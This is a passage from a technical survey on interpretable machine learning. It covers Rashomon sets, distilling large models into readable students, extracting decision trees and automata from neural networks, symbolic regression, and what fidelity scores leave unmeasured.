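With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to be included. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most lists without checking them, and it found the best one for Broward County in under a minute. Older methods add one condition at a time, choosing whichever helps most at that step. Rudin warns that they may end up with 200 conditions where five would do, which makes readable models look worse than they are.

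### Many good models for one dataset

Rudin expects accurate, readable models to exist in many fields because a great many models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well. Statisticians call these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn this into a mathematical argument. They define the Rashomon ratio as the share of all models in a class that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. Suppose the ratio is $r$ in some complex class, and the simple models are a random sample of $k$ models from that class. The chance that none of the simple models is good is then about

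$$(1-r)^k$$

If 1% of the complex models are good, 459 simple models are enough for a 99% chance that at least one of them is good.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample. The ratios they measured are also far below 1%. They estimated the ratio on 38 public datasets among decision trees seven levels deep, counting a tree as good if its error was within five percentage points of the best. The ratios they describe as large were only about $10^{-40}$ to $10^{-39}$. At $10^{-39}$, the formula would require more than $10^{39}$ simple models, but 20 yes/no features allow fewer than $4 \times 10^{11}$ trees three levels deep.

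The argument therefore depends on another of their theorems, which does not assume a random sample. It assumes instead that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that a small change to a model changes its error only slightly. Under these assumptions, a large enough Rashomon set must contain simple models. They are more realistic, but an analyst usually cannot verify them for a given problem.

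Semenova and colleagues' practical advice is easier to follow. They ran five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to large collections of trees, on all 38 datasets. On the datasets with the largest ratios, the algorithms' training results were within about five percentage points of each other, and all of them did well on new cases. They therefore recommend running several standard methods first. If these perform alike, it is probably worth searching for a readable model that is equally accurate. This procedure uses the large models only to gauge how hard the problem is, and the readable model still learns from the data. The datasets were mostly tables with a few dozen columns at most, and Semenova and colleagues warn that images may behave differently.

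*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, a 2023 follow-up, argues that noisy data make it more likely that simple models will perform well. Analysts who suspect some noise can expect this without knowing how much there is. Data from medicine and criminal justice are usually noisy.

All of this concerns whether a good simple model exists. Rudin concedes that such models may be hard to find, and a teacher is most likely to help in the search.

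### What a teacher adds

Ba and Caruana showed that training a small model on labels can fail to find a better model of about the same size. They trained networks with a single hidden layer to recognise speech sounds. A network with 8,000 hidden units got 23.1% of the sounds wrong when it learned from labelled recordings. A network of about the same size got 21.6% wrong when it learned to match the outputs of nine larger networks. Both learned from the same 1.1 million inputs, so the improvement came from the larger networks' outputs.

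The benefit depended on the student's size. Networks with only about a million parameters did about equally well with and without the teacher. A model would have to be far smaller than that for anyone to read it, so this experiment is little evidence for using a teacher to train readable models.

As described in the first section, a teacher can label as many inputs as needed, the researcher can choose them, and the teacher's outputs contain less noise than real outcomes. The reduction in noise alone can greatly lower the amount of data needed. Suppose patients of a certain kind recover with probability 0.70. An analyst needs about 84 such patients to estimate this probability with a typical error of 0.05, while a good teacher gives a number close to 0.70 from one query.

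The earlier studies of mice (350 trials instead of 3,000) and monkeys (a score of 0.55 instead of 0.11) suggest that these advantages can be large, although both teachers had also learned from extra data.

Distillation loses its advantage when data are plentiful. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, with and without teachers. Given enough text or computing time, ordinary training did at least as well as distillation. Distillation was more efficient only if the student's training stayed below a threshold that grows with the student's size, and if the teacher already existed or had other uses. Training a teacher for just one student was less efficient than spending that computing time on the student.

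Busbridge and colleagues found that a better teacher can produce a worse student. As teachers improved, students matched them less and less closely, and eventually the students' predictions got worse too. They attribute this to a gap between what the teacher and the student can represent and learn. They didn't test readable students, but the gap is likely to matter for those too, because readable students can represent much less than their teachers.

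### Distilling compared with learning from scratch

Boix-Adserà gives a mathematical account of when a teacher makes the problem easier. It builds on a standard definition of learning called PAC, for "probably approximately correct", in which an algorithm receives random inputs with their correct labels and must find a model that is almost always right. In PAC-distillation, the algorithm also receives the teacher, including all its weights. For every teacher in one class of models and every distribution of inputs, the algorithm must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, return a student from another class that disagrees with the teacher on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it must have at least a 99% chance of returning a student that agrees with the teacher on at least 98% of inputs.

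Distillation in this sense can never be harder than learning from the teacher's labels, because an algorithm that has the teacher can compute those labels itself. Boix-Adserà proves that it can be much easier. If the student class can match every teacher as closely as desired, the number of sample inputs required is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

The sizes of the two classes do not appear in this formula. Ordinary learning usually needs more examples when there are more candidate models, but in distillation the algorithm already has access to the teacher's answer to every input, so it needs samples only to determine which inputs are common.

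The result covers the number of samples needed, not the computing time, so a few hundred inputs may be enough to identify a student that would still take impossibly long to find. It also assumes that a near-perfect student exists. Readable models can rarely match a large model perfectly, so the researcher usually wants the closest match available. Boix-Adserà reports that finding the closest match can take many samples, and that for some classes no finite number is enough.

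### The parity of ten bits

A simple function shows how large the difference can be. Its input is a string of 1,000 bits, and its output is the parity of the bits at ten fixed positions, meaning 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Anyone who knows the ten positions understands the function completely, but there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible sets of ten.

Suppose a researcher has 500 random inputs with their outputs, and one output in ten is wrong. These examples are enough to identify the right set, because it would match about 450 of the recorded outputs, while a typical wrong set would match about 250 and the best wrong set about 360. But a computer that tested a billion sets per second would need about 8 million years to test every set.

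Searching for the bits one at a time does not work either. Someone who knows nine of the ten bits can still predict the output no better than chance, so a partly correct answer looks no better than a wrong one. Parity is an example of a junta, a function that depends on only $k$ of its $d$ inputs. Nobody knows a fast general method for learning juntas from noisy examples. Boix-Adserà cites a widely held conjecture that the time needed grows as a power of $d$, with an exponent that increases with $k$.

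Now suppose a network has already learned the function. The researcher gives it any input and notes the output, then flips each bit in turn, restoring it before flipping the next. The output changes only when the flipped bit is one of the ten, so the researcher knows the whole set after 1,001 queries. A computer can make that many queries almost instantly.

Most of this advantage comes from the teacher's lack of noise. When no outputs are wrong, each example is an equation that the right set must satisfy, and slightly more than 1,000 random examples would usually be enough to find the set with ordinary algebra. The researcher would not have to choose the inputs, although choosing them makes the search simpler.

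Other functions of ten bits can require more queries. If the output is 1 only when all ten bits are 1, flipping a single bit of an all-zero input doesn't change the output, so the researcher has to try other starting points. The number of steps in the method Boix-Adserà describes for juntas therefore grows with $2^k$, which is 1,024 for ten bits. This is still far fewer than searching through the sets would take.

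But the teacher has to learn the function first. If it has only the same 500 noisy examples, training it requires the same hard search, and nobody knows a way for a large network to avoid that. A network that has only memorised those examples would give meaningless answers when the researcher flips bits. Distillation is easy here because the teacher has already learned the function. Boix-Adserà presents this as an argument for learning first and distilling later. The argument is most convincing when the teacher already exists or was trained with more data or computing time than the researcher has.

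### Extracting a tree from a network

Boix-Adserà notes that finding a decision tree that matches a network is computationally hard in general if the researcher can only query the network and see its outputs. Boix-Adserà's proposed algorithm also uses the activity of the network's internal units.

This algorithm relies on an assumption about how the network stores its intermediate results. Each path through a decision tree corresponds to a statement such as "bit 3 is 1 and bit 17 is 0". The assumption is that for every such statement $s$ in the tree, some weighted sum of the network's internal activity $\varphi(x)$ gives its truth value:

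$$w_s \cdot \varphi(x) = s(x)$$

The weights $w_s$ must not be too large. Boix-Adserà calls this the linear representation hypothesis and lists many studies that support it for various networks and kinds of statement.

The algorithm starts with statements about single bits and keeps those that a weighted sum can reproduce. It extends each surviving statement by one more condition, tests the longer statements the same way, and repeats. It then combines the survivors into the tree that best matches the network. If the assumption holds and all inputs are equally likely, the running time grows only moderately with the number of bits and the size of the tree. For other distributions, it can grow exponentially with the tree's depth.

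To test the algorithm, Boix-Adserà generated random trees with 100 possible inputs, trained a network on examples from each tree, and tried to recover the tree from the network. For trees five levels deep, the most thorough search recovered trees correct on about 100% of inputs in four cases and 97% in the fifth. That search tested about 540,000 of roughly 2.5 billion statements. A much narrower search produced trees correct on 69% to 81% of inputs.

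These networks learned from data that trees had generated, so a small tree was known to describe each one. Most networks trained on real data probably have no such tree, and Boix-Adserà expects them to need students that can represent more than a small tree.

### When a teacher makes the student worse

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a case in which fitting a simple model to a network gave worse predictions than fitting it to the data. The simple model was a linear one, which predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. To measure how well such a model can imitate a network, Eshbaugh defines a linearity score:

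$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb E\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

Here $g$ is the linear model that best matches the network $f$. The score is 1 if the match is perfect, and about 0 if the linear model does no better than always predicting the network's average output. It measures fidelity to the network and does not involve the real outcomes.

| Data | Linearity score | Network's $R^2$ | Linear model fitted to the data | Linear model fitted to the network |
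|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial wave | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The last three columns give the share of the variation in the real outcomes that each model explains. On the artificial data, a straight line could not fit the wave, so both linear models failed. On the insurance data, the student matched the network closely but predicted costs worse than a linear model trained without the network. Eshbaugh writes that this happened in several cases, but the published scores show it only for the insurance data.

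The direction of this result should not be surprising. Let $g_y$ be the best linear fit to the outcomes and $g_f$ the best linear fit to the network. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-g_f)^2\big] = \mathbb E\big[(y-g_y)^2\big] + \mathbb E\big[(g_y-g_f)^2\big]$$

The last term is never negative, so the student can at best equal the model fitted directly to the data. With unlimited data and a perfect search, fitting any class of readable models directly also yields the best model in that class, so a teacher can help only when data are scarce or the search is hard. Linear models are easy to fit and need few examples when there are few inputs, so a teacher had little chance of helping on the insurance data.

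The student explains 0.11 less of the variation than the direct fit, and a gap this large is harder to account for. If both fits are exact, the loss can come only from errors in the network that a linear model can copy. The network leaves only 0.13 of the variation unexplained, so almost none of that could then come from the unpredictable part of people's medical costs, which seems unlikely. An imprecise fit or chance in the choice of test cases probably accounts for some of the gap.

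A student learns its teacher's errors if it can represent them. Ba and Caruana point out that a perfect imitation of a model makes all the same mistakes. If a network underestimates costs for every smoker by $2,000, a linear student with a term for smoking will too. If the network's errors are irregular, too high for one smoker and too low for the next, a linear student cannot reproduce them, and they largely cancel out.

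More queries do not remove a consistent error. In the example of the recovering patients, suppose the teacher gives 0.65 instead of 0.70 every time. A direct estimate from 84 real patients also has a typical error of 0.05, but with 1,000 patients that error falls to about 0.014. The teacher is therefore more accurate when data are scarce, and a direct estimate is more accurate when there are enough data.

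A student can also do better than its teacher. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of incomes, and fitted a linear student to it. The student's typical error was larger than the network's in that range but smaller in the top 10% of incomes, which the network had not seen in training. The linearity score was about 0.65 in both ranges, so it could not be used to tell where the student predicted better.

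### Fitting the same small class both ways

For a given problem, a researcher can find out by experiment whether the small model needs a large teacher. They fit two readable models of the same kind, one to the real outcomes and one to the teacher's answers, then test both on real outcomes that neither has seen. Frosst and Hinton compared two trees for handwritten digits this way, and the tree trained with the network's help was more accurate by about two percentage points.

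The comparison is fair only if both models have the same size limit and the researcher searches equally hard for each. As Rudin points out, a poor result from a weak search does not show that the readable class is too simple. The test cases must also be kept out of the teacher's training data, because the student can learn the answers from a teacher trained on them. If the teacher was trained on extra data, the researcher should also fit the readable model directly to all of that data where possible. Otherwise the student may do better only because of the extra data.

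Even a fair test may not predict how well a model will work in a new setting. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, warn that randomly chosen test cases come from the same hospital, period or population as the training cases. If a model learns a complicated pattern that exists only in one hospital, its predictions will improve on such a test but may get worse elsewhere.

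They show when it is better to leave such a pattern out. Suppose the true relationship is a straight line plus a curve, and in the new setting the curve keeps its shape but shrinks to a fraction $A$ of its old size. The squared error is then proportional to $(1-A)^2$ for a model that learned the full curve and to $A^2$ for one that learned only the line. If $A$ is 0.3, these are 0.49 and 0.09. The straight line is better whenever $A$ is below one half. This assumes that the line stays the same, and Lin and colleagues stress that linear models are not protected if it changes.

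A researcher who expects to use the model in other hospitals should hold back all the patients from at least one hospital for testing, and keep them out of the teacher's training data too.

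## Whether the explaining model is any simpler than the original

A student model that closely matches its teacher may be as hard to understand as the teacher. Researchers can usually make the student smaller by accepting a poorer match, but how much poorer depends on the form they choose for it. For example, a function that takes only a few words to describe in English can need a decision tree with more than a million leaves.

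### Trading fidelity for size

A common way to balance fidelity against size is to look for the student $g$ that minimises

$$\Pr\big[g(x)\neq f(x)\big] + \lambda\cdot\text{size}(g)$$

The first term is the share of inputs on which the student and the large model $f$ disagree, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each unit of size. CORELS, the program that finds short lists of rules, minimises the same kind of sum but uses real outcomes instead of the large model's answers.

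Suppose the best tree with 5 leaves agrees with a network on 85% of inputs, the best with 20 leaves on 93%, and the best with 200 leaves on 97%. If each tree's score is its disagreement rate plus $\lambda$ times its number of leaves, then at $\lambda = 0.001$ the scores are 0.155, 0.09 and 0.23, and the 20-leaf tree has the lowest. At $\lambda = 0.0001$ the 200-leaf tree does. Plotting the best fidelity against the maximum number of leaves gives a curve that never falls, because a larger limit still allows every smaller tree. Extraction works if the curve reaches high fidelity while the trees are still small enough to read.

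The curve researchers get also depends on how well they search. Ghose (2022), in *Data Selection*, used trees to explain how a clustering algorithm had sorted data into groups, allowing one leaf per group. A standard tree-growing method from 1984 did badly. Ghose then used an optimiser to choose the training cases over 2,000 rounds. With that sample, the old method's trees competed with those of methods designed for the task, without being any larger than before.

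Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, expects explanations to leave out more and more as models grow, because too much information overwhelms people and this limits the size of a useful explanation. But Sarkar measures complexity by the number of parameters, and a model with many parameters can still compute something simple. For example, the 48-unit network that Ji-An and colleagues analysed had essentially one changing quantity. Explanations have to lose more detail only if the function becomes more complicated as the model grows.

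A student model that is too small can mislead as well as leave out detail. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-Adaptive Inference* that a single model fitted to several groups of equal size may describe none of them. If a network predicts that a drug helps women and harms men by the same amount, a student that ignores sex will show no effect.

### Trees grown by querying

TREPAN, the algorithm Craven and Shavlik used to extract their tree for DNA promoters, starts with a single leaf and splits one leaf at a time. It splits the leaf with the most room for improvement, measured as the share of inputs that reach the leaf times the share of those inputs on which the leaf's prediction differs from the network's. A leaf that receives 30% of inputs and differs from the network on 10% of them scores 0.03. A leaf that receives 10% and differs on 40% scores 0.04, so TREPAN splits it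 first. If too few training cases reach a leaf to choose a good split, TREPAN generates more inputs and queries the network for their labels.

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) improved the way such algorithms generate inputs. An older method draws inputs at random and keeps those that reach the leaf. If each of ten questions on the way to a leaf halves the inputs, only one in 1,024 reaches it, and collecting 1,000 of them takes about a million draws. The paper's algorithm instead fits a mixture of bell curves to the training inputs. It can then draw directly from the part of the mixture that belongs to a leaf, so deep leaves get as many new inputs as shallow ones. It labels these inputs with the large model's answers and chooses the question that best separates the labels.

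In all 12 tests, the extracted trees had higher fidelity than trees from the same standard method that Ghose improved, though the gain was sometimes tiny. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the scores were 0.970 against 0.967 for one skin-disease model and 0.900 against 0.818 for one prostate-cancer model.

Two analysts could extract quite different trees from the same model. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from a model of diabetes risk, using 2,000 queries per split, and compared them node by node. On average, a pair of trees had the same question in the same place only 52% of the time. With 20,000 queries this rose to 67%, against 25% for the older method. Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of queries grows, the trees converge on the one this step-by-step procedure would grow with unlimited queries, but that tree may not be the most faithful one of its size.

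The diabetes tree did reveal a flaw in the large model. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the model classified those with any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician said these conditions have no known connection with diabetes, and suggested that patients with them were more likely to have seen a doctor, who may have recommended ways to reduce their risk. The data fitted this explanation, since similar patients with no previous visits had a higher risk than those with one. A hospital that relied on the model might have withdrawn help from people who needed it.

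That is a finding about the model. The tree is a much less reliable guide to diabetes itself, because the large model scored only 0.24, on the same scale from 0 to 1, at identifying high-risk patients.

### How large a tree people can follow

Ghose writes that several user studies have found model size to be important for interpretability, and that a tree five levels deep, for example, is probably easier to understand than one with 50. This example doesn't cover the many tree depths in between.

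Bastani and colleagues tested their trees on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The diabetes tree had 31 nodes, made up of 15 decision points and 16 leaves. The students also saw a shorter rule list for the same model, and were asked five questions about each. They had to skip any they could not answer in a minute or two.

The students answered more accurately with the tree than with the rule list, even though the tree was larger. A rule in a list applies only if every rule above it has failed, which the students found hard to track. One question required them to see that only the first three rules mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, and 65% answered it correctly, compared with 91% for the matching question about the tree. In a second test, on a program that balances a pole on a moving cart, a 15-node tree did no worse than a smaller set of rules.

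Size is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when the models have different forms. The study does not show how large a tree can get before people lose track, because each task used only one size of tree. It does suggest that people trained in machine learning can answer short questions about a tree with 16 leaves, though doctors or judges might manage fewer.

### Turning a forest into a single tree

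The large model in the diabetes study was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each learn from a different random sample of the data and then vote. A person can read any one tree but cannot easily work out the result of the vote. Since a forest consists of trees, it seems a good candidate to convert into a single tree without losing fidelity.

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, developed a method that finds the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as the forest on every possible input. The questions in a forest compare features with thresholds, such as "is the patient over 50?". Together, the thresholds cut the space of inputs into boxes, and the forest gives one answer throughout each box. If a region $R$ contains only boxes with the same answer, it needs no further questions, so its depth $\Phi(R)$ is zero. Otherwise,

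$$\Phi(R)=\min_{\text{splits of }R}\Big(1+\max\big\{\Phi(R_{\text{left}}),\,\Phi(R_{\text{right}})\big\}\Big)$$

The algorithm works through ever smaller regions and stores each result so that it never solves the same region twice. A similar calculation minimises the number of leaves. Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Even checking that a given tree matches a forest everywhere is NP-hard.

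The method was applied to forests of ten trees, each at most three levels deep. The table gives the average number of leaves over ten runs.

| Data | Whole forest | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Exact tree, least depth | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 890.1 | 2,279.4 | 35.9 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 214.6 | 450.9 | 21.5 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 169.7 | 460.1 | 79.0 |
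| Credit risk | 47.3 | 39.2 | 71.3 | 15.8 |
| Rearrest (COMPAS data) | 46.7 | 37.1 | 119.9 | 31.2 |
| Pulsars | 42.6 | 11.9 | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Average | 51.2 | 227.1 | 567.0 | 32.8 |

On three of the six datasets, the exact tree with the fewest leaves was smaller than the forest. On the other three, it was between three and 15 times as large. A single tree can get this large because it needs a separate path for every way the vote could go. For example, a forest of eleven trees that each make one yes/no test on a different feature has 22 leaves in total. A single tree has to keep testing features until six results agree, and 924 sequences of results end that way, so it needs 924 leaves. TREPAN can sometimes avoid this because it allows splits of the form "do at least six of these eleven conditions hold?", which settles the vote in one split.

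Much of an exact tree describes inputs that never occur. Vidal and colleagues give the example of inputs that are both male and pregnant. A forest still gives an answer for these, so an exact tree has to reproduce it. They therefore pruned every split that had no training cases on one side. This cut the average number of leaves from 567 to 33, while accuracy on new cases went from 80.4% to 80.3%. But the pruned tree may disagree with the forest on unusual inputs. This matters little to someone studying the disease, but it is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to know how the forest treats patients unlike those in its training data.

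Better software speeds up the search for a forest's smallest exact tree. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that leading programs for a broad class of such problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. Faster programs can find this tree for more forests, but they don't make it any smaller.

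### Trees with more complicated questions

Another way to get a smaller tree is to put more into each question. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) rebuilds a forest as a tree whose questions can combine several features. Frosst and Hinton went further in their soft decision trees, where every question uses the whole input. At each branching point, the probability of going right is

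$$p_i(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x\cdot w_i + b_i)}}$$

where $w_i$ contains one weight for every pixel. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers.

The tree for handwritten digits is eight levels deep, so it has 255 questions. Each question has a bias and one weight for each of an image's 784 pixels, which makes about 200,000 weights and biases in total. That is too many for anyone to read, but a single prediction uses only the eight questions on one path, and people can view each question's weights as a picture. In a smaller tree of the same kind, one question near the bottom separates 3s from 8s, and its picture highlights the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8.

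Frosst and Hinton found that averaging over all the leaves of the tree gave slightly better predictions than following the most likely path. They used the single path anyway, because explaining an average would involve every question in the tree.

A group of networks classified 95.9% of a set of printed capital letters correctly, and a soft tree nine levels deep that learned from them classified 81.0% correctly. These figures measure accuracy rather than fidelity, which is how often the tree agrees with the networks, but they set a limit on fidelity. The tree must disagree with the networks on at least 14.9% of the letters, so it did not capture everything they had learned.

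### The parity of 20 bits

An extreme case shows how much the form of the student matters. A network with 20 hidden units can decide whether a string of 20 bits contains an odd number of 1s. Unit $k$ switches on when at least $k$ of the bits are 1, and the output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. If three bits are 1, the first three units are on and the output is $1-1+1=1$, meaning odd. With four, it is $1-1+1-1=0$, meaning even. The network has 441 parameters: 400 weights and 20 thresholds for the hidden units, and 20 weights and a threshold for the output.

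A decision tree that tests one bit at a time needs 1,048,576 leaves to compute the same function. Changing any bit changes the answer, so the tree must test all 20 bits on every path, and it needs a separate leaf for each of the $2^{20}$ strings.

Accepting lower fidelity hardly helps. A leaf that the tree reaches before asking about every bit is right on exactly half of its strings. If all strings are equally likely and $m$ leaves come after all 20 questions, the tree's fidelity is

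$$\frac12 + \frac{m}{2^{21}}$$

A tree with 1,000 leaves therefore agrees with the network at most 50.05% of the time, and 90% agreement takes about 839,000 leaves. The algorithm of Bastani and colleagues would stop before making its first split, because it stops when no single question improves the match, and here none does.

Yet anyone can understand this network from one sentence: it checks whether the count is odd. The tree is huge because it has no way to express counting. Each path has only 20 questions, so the tree gives a short account of any one prediction, but that account only lists the bits and the answer. A reader could study hundreds of paths without noticing the rule.

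This does not make English the best language for every explanation. The sentence is short because readers already know what "odd" means. Anything can be described briefly once somebody invents a word for it, so a fair measure of simplicity has to include the effort of learning the vocabulary.

### Automata extracted from recurrent networks

For parity, a small machine called a finite automaton works almost as well as the sentence. An automaton has a fixed number of states and reads a string one symbol at a time. Each symbol either changes its state or leaves it the same, and the final state determines whether it accepts the string. Parity needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". A 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing.

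Trees are better for other functions. To check whether the first and last of 20 bits are equal, a tree needs only four leaves. An automaton needs about 40 states, because it has to remember the first bit and track its position.

Automata are a natural choice for explaining recurrent networks because both read a sequence step by step and carry an internal state. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extract automata with L*, an algorithm from 1987. L* requires a teacher that can answer whether it accepts a given string and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is incorrect, the teacher must also supply a string on which it is wrong.

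For parity, L* starts with one state for the empty string, which is even. It queries "1", gets a different answer, and adds a second state. The queries "10" and "11" show where the next symbol leads from the second state. L* then proposes the two-state automaton, and the teacher confirms it. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024), which applies this approach to transformers, notes that finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard, while L*, by using queries, needs time that grows only moderately with the number of states.

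It is easy to test whether a network accepts a given string, but there is no practical way to check an automaton against the network on every possible string. Weiss and colleagues instead compare the L* automaton with a second, rougher one built from the network's internal activity, all of which they treat at first as one state. Whenever the two automata classify a string differently, they run it through the network. If the L* automaton is wrong, they return the string to L* as a correction. If the rougher one is wrong, they split one of its states in two. Every correction therefore responds to a real mistake, but agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network.

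In one experiment, Weiss and colleagues generated nine random automata with ten states each and trained a network on each one. They then extracted an automaton from each network. Eight of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and the ninth had 155. Each agreed with its network on at least 99.8% of test strings on average. An older method, which divides the range of each internal unit into equal parts, often produced more than 60,000 states from the same networks without finishing. An extraction method can therefore produce a huge explaining model even when a small one exists.

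The results were less tidy for strings with balanced parentheses. No finite automaton can recognise these to unlimited depth, because it would need another state for each level of nesting. Each correction led L* to add one more level, and after eight levels the automaton agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings. A person who looked at the sequence of automata might well guess that the network counts open parentheses. The network had made no mistakes on some 44,600 training strings, but one of the last corrections was an unbalanced string that it wrongly accepted, so the counting rule describes the language correctly but the network only approximately.

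Extraction failed on a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network had made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the method found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which have no @ sign. L* kept adding states to account for such cases, and after three minutes it produced an automaton with 134 states that was barely better than guessing. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned. The rule for a valid address is short, so the network was far more complicated than the pattern it was trained to recognise.

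### Formulas for the parts of a network

Physicists usually want a formula. Symbolic regression searches for one by combining variables, constants and operations such as addition and exponentials, and scoring each candidate on accuracy and simplicity. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the method cannot handle large problems directly.

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) train a network with separate parts, then look for a formula for each part. Suppose the answer combines two unknown functions, and a search has to consider a billion formulas for each. Searching for both at once means considering $10^{18}$ pairs, which would take more than 30,000 years at a million candidates a second. If a network has already learned the two functions separately, searching for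 them one after the other takes about half an hour.

Cranmer and colleagues' network predicts how particles accelerate. For each pair of particles, one part of the network computes a list of numbers, called a message. The network adds up all the messages that a particle receives, and another part turns the total into an acceleration. Newton's physics has the same structure, with forces as the messages and division by mass as the final step. But the network does not have to use forces, and when the messages could contain 100 numbers, they were not recognisable as forces.

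Cranmer and colleagues then either limited each message to as many numbers as the space has dimensions, or kept all 100 and penalised large values, which pushes most of the numbers towards zero. For particles in two dimensions, the table shows how much of the variation in the most active message numbers the true forces explain.

| Force between particles | 100 numbers, no penalty | Only 2 numbers | 100 numbers with penalty |
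|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to $1/r$ | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Proportional to $1/r^2$ | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

Without a restriction, the messages could not have yielded a short formula for the force. The penalty revealed the forces in three of the four cases and failed for electric charges. The networks with this penalty also predicted best in most cases. This approach falls between the two routes, because the network stays large but training pushes it towards a form that people can read afterwards.

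The same method recovered known force laws from the networks. Cranmer and colleagues also tried it on a problem with no known answer, a detailed simulation of dark matter. The network predicted the density of matter at one clump's location from the positions, velocities and masses of nearby clumps. Symbolic regression then gave a new formula for this relationship.

On data unlike those used in training, the extracted formulas predicted better than the network. They must have disagreed with the network on those data, which lowered their fidelity to it. After the search, Cranmer and colleagues also adjust the constants in their formulas to fit the original data. This pulls the formulas away from the network, as the true labels that Hinton and colleagues added to distillation pull a student model away from its teacher.

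### Networks that may have no short description

All these methods work only if the large model has a short description. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that networks that recognise objects have one, because they expect object recognition to resemble Go in this respect. If they are right, a student model trained to imitate such a network must be either long or inaccurate. They conclude that researchers should try to understand a network through its architecture, objective and learning rule, and they conjecture that the same is true of brains.

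A few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, predict a gas's behaviour very well even though nobody can list the position of every atom. This works because the atoms are interchangeable and their individual movements average out. A common reply is that networks might have similar summary quantities, but the comparison is not reassuring because training gives each weight in a network its own value.

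The training code, the random starting weights and the data fully determine a trained network. The code is short, and a single number can generate the starting weights, so the length of a full description of the network depends mainly on the data. No short rule generates photographs of the world, but where a short rule did generate the data, the rule can replace the data in the description, and the network may have a short description too.

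The clearest successes so far fit this pattern. Parity, the ten-state automata and the force laws all involved data generated by a short rule. The main example in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) was also simple from the start, though in a slightly different sense. It is a network of 5,000 units whose pattern of connections confines its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers are enough to describe the activity at any moment.

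Evidence from networks trained on less regular data is harder to interpret. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports that deep networks can compress their training data even after counting the bits needed to describe their parameters. A network that had only memorised its examples would save nothing, so these networks must have found real regularities. But a description can be much shorter than the data and still be too long to read. A million labels drawn from 1,000 categories take about 10 million bits. Halving that would leave 5 million bits, roughly the length of a 100,000-word book.

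Training can make a network simpler. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its examples for a long time, then suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. Measures of the network's internal complexity usually fall at that point. A network that has learned the rule may therefore be easier to compress than one that has memorised examples. The email network is consistent with this, since it had learned something other than the rule and no small automaton matched it. But most work on grokking uses small networks and artificial tasks that have a rule to learn.

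The compact V4 models are a more demanding test because they predict responses to ordinary photographs. They compressed well, but each covers only one neuron. Similarly, the replacement models that researchers build for language models are readable only in small pieces, such as the part active for one prompt. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is about the whole network, and nobody has yet produced a description of a whole object-recognition network that a person can read.

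Their alternative is also difficult because the training data are too large for anyone to know. The same code can produce a network that recognises dogs or one that reads X-rays, depending on the data. Sarkar calculates that 50 people, spending 30 seconds on each picture, would need nearly 300 working days to check the labels of the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for training object-recognition networks. Reading the text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take 1,000 people almost four years. Someone who understood every line of the email network's training code would still have no reason to expect the network to accept "25.net". Weiss and colleagues discovered that it does by querying it, which took less than two seconds.

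## Whether the explaining model shows what the large model does

An explaining model small enough to read may still misdescribe the large model. It can give different answers on the few inputs that matter most, or reach the same answers in a different way.

### What a fidelity score leaves open

Suppose a large model sorts cases into two classes and is right on 90% of them, and an explaining model agrees with it on 95% of them, giving a fidelity score of 95%. With two classes, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree. The explaining model's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 85%, if the large model is right in every disagreement, to 95%, if the explaining model is. The fidelity score is the same across that range.

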